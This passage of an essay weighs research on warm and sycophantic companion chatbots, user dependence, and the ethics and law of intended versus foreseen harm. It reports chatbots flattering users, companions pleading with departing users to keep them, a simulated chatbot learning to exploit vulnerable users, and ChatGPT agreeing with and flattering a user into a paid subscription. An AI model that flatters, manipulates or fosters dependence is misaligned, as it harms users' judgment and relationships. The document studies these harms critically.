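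A chatbot can also displace other relationships, though a housebound person with few visitors has far fewer to lose. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who liked her AI boyfriend because "I don't have to deal with his family, kids, or his friends". They worry that people who get used to a companion without needs of its own will expect the same from humans and lose chances to grow by dealing with disagreement. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, add that some of the harm falls on other people, such as a wife whose husband now confides in an app.

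Grief at losing a chatbot is painful, but it doesn't show that the bond was bad, just as grief for a friend doesn't show that friendship is harmful. Grief counts against a company mainly when the bond gave the user little benefit or when the company could have avoided or softened the loss. Manzini and colleagues say that anyone who meets another person's needs tends to have power over them, and should use it attentively and responsibly. A company that lets people rely on its chatbot for years would then owe them at least some warning before withdrawing it.

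Finally, an attached user may wrongly believe that the chatbot returns the feeling. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions simulated emotions and claimed personal experiences. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people who talked to the warm versions rated the chatbot 14 points closer to a friend than people who talked to the cold versions did. They also came to rate AI in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on really being conscious. A single conversation did not change the belief that AI really is conscious. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's affection as fiction isn't deceived in this way, though she may still become dependent on it.

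### What a month of warmth did to people

Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions of the chatbot left people sadder at the end of conversations than cold ones did. This might have been justified if the warmth had also improved their lives. The team measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the results into an emotional health score and a social health score. The warm versions made no detectable difference to either score.

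The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, and the true difference is probably within 0.05 standard deviations of zero. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. A gain of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group past only about two people in a hundred.

Talking to a warm version did immediately improve how people felt by about 2.5 points more than talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. People rated the two versions as equally helpful throughout. What they talked about mattered slightly more to their health. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed British politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that this was a missed opportunity rather than direct harm, because people who talked about their feelings all month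 were no worse off than a separate group who used the chatbot only once.

The team also looked for signs of dependence in individuals. Among participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more, judging by their sadness at parting, while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one, it was one more for every 11. The pattern is much milder than addiction. It is only a change in people's ratings over four weeks, and some people would have shown it by chance.

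*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that gives less cause for concern. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, but the result is a reason not to treat every habit as a sign of emotional dependence.

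*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the month but socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

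Heavier users had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and dependence, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But people chose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the results may not apply to people who talk to a companion for hours.

The expressive voice in this trial is the closest thing to a developer's choice about warmth. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were less dependent on it than those who typed. That seems to favour warmth, but the expressive voice also made people use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and people who used it for longer tended to be more dependent on it. The two tendencies may roughly cancel out, which would fit the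 newspaper summary that the voice made no difference.

### What people do less of

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid people to stop using AI. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block access. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw other people in person more. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The break had no detectable effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

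These participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants said they had never used AI socially. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. So a chatbot can displace human contact just by being useful, without anyone becoming attached. A developer can't prevent this just by making its chatbot less affectionate, and on most accounts it would be a side effect of giving good answers.

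The effect was small, and participants knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most attached users.

The evidence about people who use chatbots for company covers a longer period but is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who at follow-up were talking to chatbots more intensively, or confiding in them more, spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The links were weak and may run the other way, since someone whose friends have moved away might see fewer people and talk to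 a chatbot more. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first.

### When approval rises along with the harm

High ratings may not show a benefit, though a developer might argue that they do because users are the best judges of what is good for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that argument. In one of its experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

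People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in another experiment, which used 804 people and invented conflicts. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions right after the conversation and did not check whether people later apologized. Still, training a chatbot on these ratings would have made its advice worse, and some of the harm would have fallen on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot.

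Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Most regularly discussed personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that was flattering, neutral or challenging, and the rest had no chatbot. By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to take their problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version, but they spent just as much time with others, and their emotional well-being did not differ.

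Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering chatbot lowered satisfaction because it made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did. They chose topics on which flattery was likely to do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller. All three versions of the chatbot had the same instructions on tone, which suggests the harm came from agreeing with people rather than from being friendly. If so, a developer could remove much of the flattery and keep the chatbot friendly.

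### How serious, how likely and whose doing

Proportionality requires comparing these harms with the good that the developer sought. The measured harms are small on average, but researchers can't ethically let participants come to serious harm, and Kirk and colleagues monitored people's welfare throughout. The trials are therefore weak evidence about the worst outcomes, such as the deaths over which families have sued OpenAI. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) draws on tens of thousands of screenshots that people had posted of their conversations with companion chatbots. The chatbots mirrored users' emotions closely, and some of the conversations involved abuse or self-harm. People tend to post striking conversations, though, so we can't infer from the screenshots how common such conversations are.

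Even a milder harm can affect many people. If a million people moved from a cold chatbot to a warm one, and one in 23 came to want it more while liking it less as a result, about 43,000 people would be affected. But developers usually choose between a fairly warm version and a slightly warmer one, and the difference in harm may be much smaller.

Part of the attachment would also have arisen without the added warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week on average, and it rose more with the warm versions. When judging a decision to add warmth, we should count only the extra sadness. The rest should be weighed against the far greater benefits of offering a chatbot at all.

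The company may add that if its chatbot were less warm, people would use a rival's. This is probably true of some people who want a companion. It is less convincing for someone who came for help with her homework and became attached to whatever manner the company had chosen. And if every company could use this excuse, none would be responsible for a harm they all helped to cause.

It also matters who suffers the harm. An adult who enjoys a companion, understands the risk and accepts it has a different complaint from a user's friend who never gets an apology because a chatbot advised the user against giving one. The company's profit explains why it acted, but should count for little here because it is a poor justification for someone else's dependence.

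### Small gains for many and large losses for a few

Suppose that out of every 1,000 users, a warmer chatbot makes 980 slightly happier and leaves 20 seriously dependent. Suppose also that each of the 980 gains 1 unit of well-being and each of the 20 loses 40. The total gain is 980 and the total loss is 800, so the warmer chatbot produces a net gain of 180 units.

Many people would reject that conclusion, because nobody in the larger group gains anything comparable to what each of the 20 loses. If small pleasures could be added up, enough of them would justify a suicide. One alternative is to compare people one at a time and ask who has the strongest complaint. Someone who became seriously dependent would have a much stronger complaint about the warm version than someone who got less cheerful recipes would have about the plain one.

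The defender can reply that everyone accepts small risks of serious harm for convenience, for example by driving to the shops. But drivers know that people die on the roads, whereas a user who hasn't heard that some people become dependent on chatbots hasn't accepted that risk. The people most at risk may also be the least able to judge it.

The example also assumes that all the large effects are losses. Brandon Estrella said that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, and Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of Replika users credited the chatbot with easing suicidal thoughts. These people can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, but it would be wrong to dismiss their accounts. If they are right, the users most at risk of harm may also benefit the most. The developer then has to compare serious benefits with serious harms among vulnerable people, and the mild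 pleasure of everyone else hardly matters. The developer also has to ask whether the benefit depends on the extra warmth, since a chatbot could perhaps talk someone out of suicide without having told them for months that it loved them.

Kirk and colleagues' null result can't settle this question. If one user in fifty lost a full standard deviation of emotional health, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is compatible with their result.

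It is also hard to predict which users are vulnerable. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery affects people with weaker social ties more and found no sign that it does. Fang and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people who tend to form strong attachments ended up lonelier. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, however, a chatbot learned to identify vulnerable users from descriptions of them and exploit them. Developers may be able to identify such users too, in order to protect them, though real users don't come with descriptions that state their weaknesses.

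### What the extra hearts cost Meta

Meta's test with heart reactions provides one of the few public figures for what a developer gives up to gain approval. The table splits the increase in the weight on hearts into two steps, with all percentages relative to the version with no weight on hearts.

| Change in the weight on hearts | Extra hearts | Helpfulness lost | Helpfulness lost for each 1% more hearts |
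|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.1 | 9.7% | 4% | 0.41% |
| From 0.1 to 0.3 | 18.3% | 12% | 0.66% |

Helpfulness fell about 60% more per additional heart in the second step than in the first, so a developer that values helpfulness has a weaker case for the second step.

This figure is less reliable than it looks, because the 9.7% is so uncertain. If the true gain was 19%, near the top of the plausible range, each heart in the second step came with about six times as much downside as in the first. If it was 1%, near the bottom, the first step had the greater downside per heart. The table also omits safety. Unsafe responses to test prompts rose by a similar amount at both weights, so nearly all of that increase came with the first step, which makes the lower weight look worse than the table suggests.

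Most importantly, Han and colleagues did not report measuring attachment, so nobody can add it to the table. The second step brought roughly 18 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. If it also left one more person seriously dependent for every 100,000 replies, the developer would be accepting that person's dependence in return for 18 hearts and whatever pleasure they represent. That pleasure may be considerable, since most people who like a reply don't tap anything. But the developer can't reasonably believe that the pleasure outweighed the dependence without having looked for the dependence.

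### Less harmful ways to please users

A developer can't justify a more harmful version, even one that does more good than harm overall, if a much less harmful version would provide most of the benefit. This is sometimes easy to judge. In the study of companion apps, a companion that pleaded with departing users kept them for less than half a minute longer than one that said a neutral goodbye. A company could remove the pleading with almost no loss to itself and without taking away anything users wanted.

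Giving approval a lower weight in training is the simplest general remedy, but it may not reduce attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm chatbots produced the most attachment, because extremely warm ones put people off. Toning down an overbearing chatbot could therefore increase attachment. The coldest version also carried a risk for participants who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. So the developer needs to measure attachment at each weight it considers and can't assume that a lower weight means less harm.

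Meta could also leave companionship chats out of the approval signal. Its largest gains came from these conversations, so it would lose many of its extra hearts. But it would no longer be rewarding the chatbot for what it says to lonely people, and could more credibly deny using their attachment to win approval. However, a chatbot that learns a warm manner from recipe requests may also use it with lonely people. People also change how they use a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that those who used Character.AI most intensively at first were using it more for companionship a year later. And among the heavier users in Fang and colleagues' trial, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones.

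Delayed ratings would correct a different fault in the signal. The warm chatbots lost most of their early lead in engagement during Kirk and colleagues' experiment, so a developer that waited a month for ratings would give warmth only about a third as much credit. The developer would have to account for users who had left by then, because those who remained might be the most attached. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to model than immediate reactions.

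Asking a different question might also help. Participants found warm and cold chatbots equally helpful, so asking about helpfulness would not have favored warmth in that experiment. But asking about helpfulness would not have been enough to offset flattery in Cheng and colleagues' study, where participants thought more highly of the answers that flattered them. A developer might learn more by asking people some weeks later how the advice worked out, such as whether they had made up with their sister.

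Letting users choose a style respects their wishes but leaves much of the problem unsolved. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They chose it mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was more useful. Manzini and colleagues suggest that developers learn from therapists, who are friendly but keep some emotional distance. They also raise the possibility of telling adults when they have been using an assistant for a long time.

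Manzini and colleagues mention firmer limits for children, such as time limits that parents can set. Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues studied only adults, so the case for these limits rests less on measured harm than on children's weaker ability to understand what they are agreeing to. Limits may also hurt a teenager who has nobody else to talk to late at night. A developer could refuse to offer minors romantic personas and end their long social conversations, while leaving homework help and crisis advice available at any hour.

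## Whether intending is worse than foreseeing

Under the milder form of the principle of double effect, justifying a release takes greater benefits if users' attachment was a means than if it was a side effect. Some philosophers reply that an agent's intention has no bearing on what the agent may do. If they are right, finding out what a company intended helps us judge the company, but not whether its release was wrong.

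### Two companies with the same chatbot

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, that each release the same warm chatbot to a million people. Both correctly expect it to help most users and to leave about 20,000 attached in a way that is bad for them. Alder's business plan depends on those 20,000 continuing to pay because they are attached. Birch's plan would work just as well if nobody became attached, and its managers regret that some will. By the substitution test, Alder intends the attachment and Birch only foresees it.

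In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) gives a reason to doubt the common view that Alder acts wrongly even if Birch does not. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may follow his superiors' orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be absurd, she says, to answer that he may if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children, as if he should decide by examining his own intentions. It would sound just as odd to tell Alder's executives that they may release the chatbot as long as they stop hoping people will get attached to it.

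Thomson's other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says Alfred may give it to her, since she needs it to live. He would be gravely at fault for giving it to her intending to kill her, but fault is separate from permissibility, since people can be at fault for doing something permissible and can do something wrong without being at fault.

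T. M. Scanlon largely agrees in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He discusses a later example of Thomson's, in which a doctor gives a dying patient a lethal dose of painkiller and relishes the thought of being rid of him. If the dose is permissible, the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty. Similarly, people who would benefit from Alder's chatbot should not have to wait for a company with better intentions to offer it.

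### What the terror bomber lacks

If intentions don't affect permissibility, something else must explain why terror bombing is wrong. Scanlon argues that the rules of war allow deadly force only for a military objective, and that killing civilians isn't one, even if it would end the war sooner. The terror bomber therefore has no justification for his raid, whatever he intends. A raid that destroys a factory and also demoralizes the public is permissible only if destroying the factory would be enough to justify it.

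We can judge Alder in the same way by leaving out the money it makes from people's dependence and counting only the help that the chatbot gives its users, which is the same for Birch. If that help justifies the harm, both companies may release the chatbot, and if it doesn't, neither may. Alder has still reasoned badly, because it treats people's dependence as a point in favour of the release. According to Scanlon, it is easy to mistake a fault in someone's reasoning for what makes the action wrong.

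Scanlon thinks intentions can matter morally. In later work he argued that they affect what an action means, including what it shows about the agent's attitude to other people, and that they help us predict what the agent will do. Alder's users might read all of its kind messages differently if they saw the business plan, even though Birch's users receive the same messages.

An intention can also make an action wrong indirectly. Scanlon imagines telling his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but is planning to turn them into a comic novel. The friend wrongs him by letting him go on talking, even if the novel never appears, because Scanlon would not confide in him if he knew about the plan. Alder's users would have a similar complaint if the company had told them that the chatbot was designed only for their benefit. But the complaint depends on what they believed. If Alder had advertised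 its real plan and people had signed up anyway, they would not have this complaint, even though Alder's intention would be the same.

Birch's regret may also count for less than Birch expects. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, objects to the phrase "merely foreseen" because it makes the agent sound like a spectator. When Gill drinks a lot of gin to get drunk, knowing she risks a hangover, she accepts that risk as part of what she has chosen, rather than just predicting it. Birch likewise accepted the attachment when it released the chatbot. Roughley thinks how far we can attribute an effect to someone depends on how likely they thought it was. Alder and Birch made the same forecast, so on this view the attachment is equally attributable to both.

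### In defence of the distinction

One reply is that Thomson has misunderstood the principle. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, distinguishes a type of act from a particular person's performance of it. On his version, permissibility depends on whether that type of act can be justified in the circumstances without relying on the harm as a means, not on the agent's own motive. Alfred is permitted to give his wife the medicine because it will cure her, even though that isn't his reason for giving it. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, similarly reformulates the principle in terms of the intentions an agent could have.

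This defence answers Thomson, but it also means that Alder may release its chatbot whenever Birch may, so the principle can't be used to condemn Alder alone. The defence is more useful for judging particular features. When a companion app pleads with users who are trying to leave, it keeps them mainly by making them feel guilty or rude. The pleading is hard to justify without relying on those feelings, so it would probably be impermissible on FitzPatrick's version even if nobody at the company had planned it. But the result depends on how one describes the type of act. "Releasing a friendly chatbot" is easy to justify, and a company could use that description to hide features like the pleading.

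Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, defends the stronger claim that the difference between intending and foreseeing bears on acts, not only on the people who perform them. He thinks the disagreement is partly about whether people can put themselves in moral dilemmas. Alfred's case shows how this might happen. If he can't stop wanting his wife dead, he would do wrong by giving her the medicine with that intention and also by withholding it. Someone who accepts such dilemmas can say that Alfred should have had a different intention in the first place, while anyone who doesn't will find Thomson's verdict much more natural.

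Quinn's claim about using people gives a reason to treat the two companies differently even when the consequences are the same. Alder exercises direct agency, because it makes people's fondness serve its purposes and harms them through it, while Birch does not. Thomson doubts that using people is an especially bad way to harm them. She imagines a workman on a subway track with a train coming. He could pull another workman out of an alcove and take his place, squeeze into the alcove and crush him, or push him in front of the train to stop it. Only the push uses the other man, but she thinks all three are equally bad. Someone who crushes a man to get into an alcove treats him as if he weren't there, which is no more respectful than using him.

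Her example may be too extreme to show whether intending harm is worse than foreseeing it. All three killings are so clearly wrong that a slight difference between them would be hard to notice. Quinn says only that harming people by using them requires a greater benefit to justify it. That requirement would matter most for a release whose benefits barely outweigh its harms. If Alder's release is like that, it may be wrong even though Birch's is not.

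The strongest reason to care about Alder's intention is practical. The two companies have had the same effects so far, but this is unlikely to last. If a routine update makes the chatbot less warm and the attachment fades, Alder will want to restore the warmth, while Birch's managers will be relieved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that people who regret causing a harm can be expected to try to avoid or reduce it.

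Thomson and Scanlon could accept this argument, because it treats the intention only as evidence of what Alder will do later. But a board or regulator usually has to judge a service that the company will keep changing, so that evidence matters a great deal. Looking for the intention is also less odd here than in the pilot's case, because a company often writes down its intention in a business case or a list of targets, and directors who ask what a release depends on can change the plan if they don't like the answer.

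The prediction could still be wrong. Alder has a financial reason to measure attachment, so it may notice sooner when users are in trouble. Birch's managers may regret attachment in general but never measure it, in which case their regret would not help protect users.

### The chairman and the environment

People's moral views also affect whether they call an effect intentional. In the best-known experiment on this, Knobe (2003, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story to read. In it, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. Some participants,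 chosen at random, read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said that he did not help it intentionally. Yet in both stories he has the same goal and cares equally little about the environment. By the substitution test, the effect is a side effect in both.

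Knobe then tried a military story on 42 other people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking the hill. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said that he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said that he did not do this intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. Those who gave more praise or blame were also more likely to call the effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggests that people's readiness to blame may explain their judgments about intention, but the correlation would also fit if those judgments affected how much they blamed. *The Knobe Effect*, a later review, reports that researchers have replicated the result with other stories, cultures and age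 groups.

Scanlon points out that "intentionally" can mean only that someone knew what they were doing, or it can refer to their reasons for doing it. Neither meaning explains why the participants' answers differed so much, because the chairman knew about the effect in both stories and it wasn't his reason for acting in either.

This is a problem for anyone who uses double effect to judge a company. Someone who already thinks badly of companies that sell artificial friends may disapprove of users' attachment, conclude for that reason that Birch intended it, and then cite the intention as the reason for disapproving. Birch's managers differ somewhat from the chairman because they do care about the harm, and people might judge them more kindly. But executives whose only recorded comment is about revenue look very much like him.

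### Trying the test on a welcome emotion

A judge can guard against this bias by imagining the same evidence about an emotion that everyone welcomes. Suppose a company's researchers predict that a new version will make anxious students feel calmer before exams. Calmer students turn out to leave more hearts, the release committee notes this in its minutes, and the company releases the version. If we would want more evidence before saying that the company set out to calm anxious students, we should also want more before saying, on similar evidence, that it set out to make people dependent.

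The same check works for Meta's choice of hearts, which correlated with retention and were common in "AI bonding" conversations. If those conversations had instead mostly helped shy people make friends, few of us would conclude from these facts alone that Meta had been trying to help them. So the facts alone don't show that Meta was trying to make people attached. The check gives a different result for Alder, because a company whose business plan counted on students feeling calmer would clearly intend to calm them.

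The comparison has to account for which aims companies would rather not disclose. A company trying to calm students would probably advertise it, so silence would be evidence that it had no such aim. Silence is weaker evidence that a company doesn't want people to become dependent, because a company that did would have good reason not to mention it. The check also can't correct a judge who has the facts wrong.

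### Manipulation as carelessness

Even a careful judge may never find out what a company intended, but some accounts of wrongdoing don't require knowing that. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons they have for it. The manipulator would have used the same method even if it hadn't shown them any reasons.

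Klenk rejects the common view that manipulation has to be hidden. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. This would be manipulation even if she understood what he was doing. The same is true when people recognize a companion's pleading as a tactic but stay to be polite.

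The 2021 definition still requires an aim, but not the one that is hard to prove. A developer that trains a chatbot to earn heart reactions is trying to get people to tap a button, whether or not it wants them to become attached. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a weaker requirement that the influence have a function, such as keeping people on a website. He also now calls the carelessness "indifference". A video recommender can have this function even if no designer intended its effect on a particular viewer. It is also indifferent in Klenk's sense, because giving the viewer good reasons to watch plays no part in how it selects the next video.

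This account works better than double effect when training makes a chatbot warmer without anyone having chosen warmth. If training kept warm replies only because they scored well, they were manipulative from the start, regardless of when the company found out. Birch's regret makes no difference if it trained its chatbot the same way Alder did.

Not all warmth is wrong on this account, either. Klenk accepts that we often have good reasons for feelings we haven't reflected on. A grieving man has reason to take comfort from a kind word, and a developer might choose a gentle tone because it helps him take that comfort. It is harder to see what reason he has to be comforted by "I missed you" from a chatbot that did not miss him.

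The main problem with Klenk's account is its breadth. He admits that it makes very many ordinary sales manipulative, as well as much of what parents do with small children, and he replies that manipulation is not always wrong. In the 2024 article, he is also inclined to call a politician manipulative for giving voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win the election. By the same reasoning, a company that gives people correct tax advice only because it sells would be manipulating them, though they have little to complain about. We therefore need another theory to determine which manipulation is wrong and how wrong it is. With double effect, we at least start from a harm and consider how much good would justify it.

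### Loyalty to the user

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, compares AI developers with trustees and other fiduciaries, who have power over important interests of people who rely on them and can't adequately protect themselves. Employers have such power without being fiduciaries, so Lange adds that a fiduciary must have undertaken to act in the other person's interest. He thinks a developer can do this through design, by building an assistant that seems attentive and concerned and so invites people to rely on it over weeks or months.

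Lange derives four duties from this relationship: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from is disloyal even if the investment does well, because her own interest has affected her judgment. Similarly, a developer is disloyal if it puts its interest in engagement ahead of users' interests when shaping the chatbot, even if it intends no harm and nobody is harmed.

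The severity of the problem depends on what the developer measures. Training on signs that users benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect measure of benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the ratings are misleading and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict of interest. If Birch decides what to release based on return visits, it has the same conflict as Alder, however much its managers regret the attachment.

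A developer has to remove such a conflict if it can. Otherwise, it has to stop the conflict from influencing its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for retention from those who design the training, and by letting independent reviewers examine the results. If that fails, it has to give up the activity. Lange thinks chatbot developers will find separation harder than financial advisers do, because an adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, while a chatbot's engagement score may be closely tied to what its training rewards.

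Outsiders can check for a conflict of interest much more easily than for an intention, because they only need to know which measures influence which decisions. Lange's duty of care also makes it easier to judge companies that don't look for harm, because a developer that could reasonably have detected a pattern of harm and didn't has failed in this duty even if nobody there suspected anything. Candour rules out a companion's promise to be there forever when its maker may discontinue it next year, because the promise misrepresents the relationship whatever the company intended.

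However, the account makes it harder to explain why Alder seems worse than Birch. If both choose their releases based on retention, both are disloyal, although only one has built its business on people's dependence. The account also applies only to continuing relationships, so it may not protect someone who uses a chatbot once, and Lange leaves open what it implies for models that people run on their own computers. People also disagree about whether companies like these are fiduciaries at all. Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries warned that the label might hinder stronger measures. Lange replies that his proposal is narrower and should supplement regulation, not replace it.

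The duty of good faith can work against a company trying to reduce attachment. Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it thinks this is better for them. The developer expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change in advance and explains the reason. Lange says the developer still acts in bad faith, because users never authorized it to remake the assistant according to its own view of what is good for them. If Birch made its chatbot less warm for the sake of its attached users, they could make the same complaint, although the duty of care would support Birch if it had found a pattern of harm. Under double effect, Birch would need to show only that the change was proportionate.

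## How courts and statutes treat intended and foreseen dependence

Judges and legislators have long had to decide whether causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it knowingly, and their answers vary with the kind of case. In most of the claims US states have brought against OpenAI, it hardly matters whether the company wanted people to depend on ChatGPT.

### Purpose, knowledge and near certainty

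The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, ranks four guilty states of mind from most to least serious: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. People act with purpose if they consciously aim to cause the result, and with knowledge if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have.

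The Model Penal Code's first two grades of culpability, purpose and knowledge, roughly match intending and foreseeing, but for many crimes either is enough. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on the cargo, certain that the pilot will die, commits murder under the Code even if he would be glad if the pilot survived.

In tort cases, where injured people sue for compensation, American courts treat a harm as intended if the defendant either desired it or knew with substantial certainty that it would result, as Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent*. They cite *Garratt v. Dailey*, a 1955 case about a five-year-old boy who moved a chair just before a woman sat down. The court held that he could be liable for battery if he had known with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, whether or not he wanted to hurt her.

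English judges once presumed that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their actions. Parliament ended that rule in 1967. In a murder trial where the defendant's aim is in doubt, the jury may now find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realized this. Lawyers still disagree about whether such foresight is intention or only evidence of it. English judges have also applied something like the doctrine of double effect in medicine. In the 1957 trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams, the judge accepted that a doctor who gives drugs solely to relieve pain does not commit murder, even if the drugs are likely to shorten the patient's life.

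### A side effect that a court would call intended

Suppose Birch, the company that regrets its users' attachment, wants recordings of natural conversation to improve its speech recognition. It gives 30 lonely volunteers a warm chatbot for three months. In four earlier trials, nearly every volunteer became dependent on the chatbot and suffered badly when the trial ended, so the managers are almost certain that this will happen again. They would be delighted if it didn't, and the recordings would be just as useful.

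Under the substitution test, the dependence is a side effect. Under the tort rule, Birch intends it, because its managers know it is substantially certain to follow. Intent alone would not make Birch liable. The obvious claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, also requires outrageous conduct, and the volunteers may have consented to the risk.

The rule is harder to apply to a product with a million users. A car manufacturer can be certain that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes, but it would be odd to say it intends the deaths. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of tort law, recommends limiting the rule to harm to a particular person or a small group. If courts follow that advice, OpenAI's estimate that over a million users showed signs of heightened attachment would not establish intent in tort, because the company couldn't have known in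 advance which users those would be.

The table compares these cases with the case of Alder, whose business plan depends on attached users. The comparison assumes that the dependence is the relevant kind of harm.

| | Alder relies on dependence | Birch expects it among 30 volunteers | Birch expects it among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Intended | Side effect | Side effect |
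| Model Penal Code | Purpose | Knowledge | Probably knowledge |
| American tort law | Intended | Intended | Probably not intended |

### What Florida alleges

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT imitates empathy "to supplant human relationships", and that this gives OpenAI more conversations to train on and leads users to buy more expensive subscriptions. The state calls the design "purposeful" and says that it "creates growing reliance on ChatGPT". If Florida proved all this, it would show that users' reliance was a means in OpenAI's plan.

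These are only allegations so far, and Florida supports the claim about purpose mainly by describing what ChatGPT does. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school and came to believe he was making a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of them and flattered him in 91%. This is good evidence that the chatbot behaved badly, but weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to, since training can produce behaviour that nobody chose.

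Florida is less definite about OpenAI's intent toward teenagers. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act like their friend, and calls this "reckless" at best and "willful" at worst. Plaintiffs have good reason to allege both, because they may be able to prove recklessness even if they can't prove willfulness.

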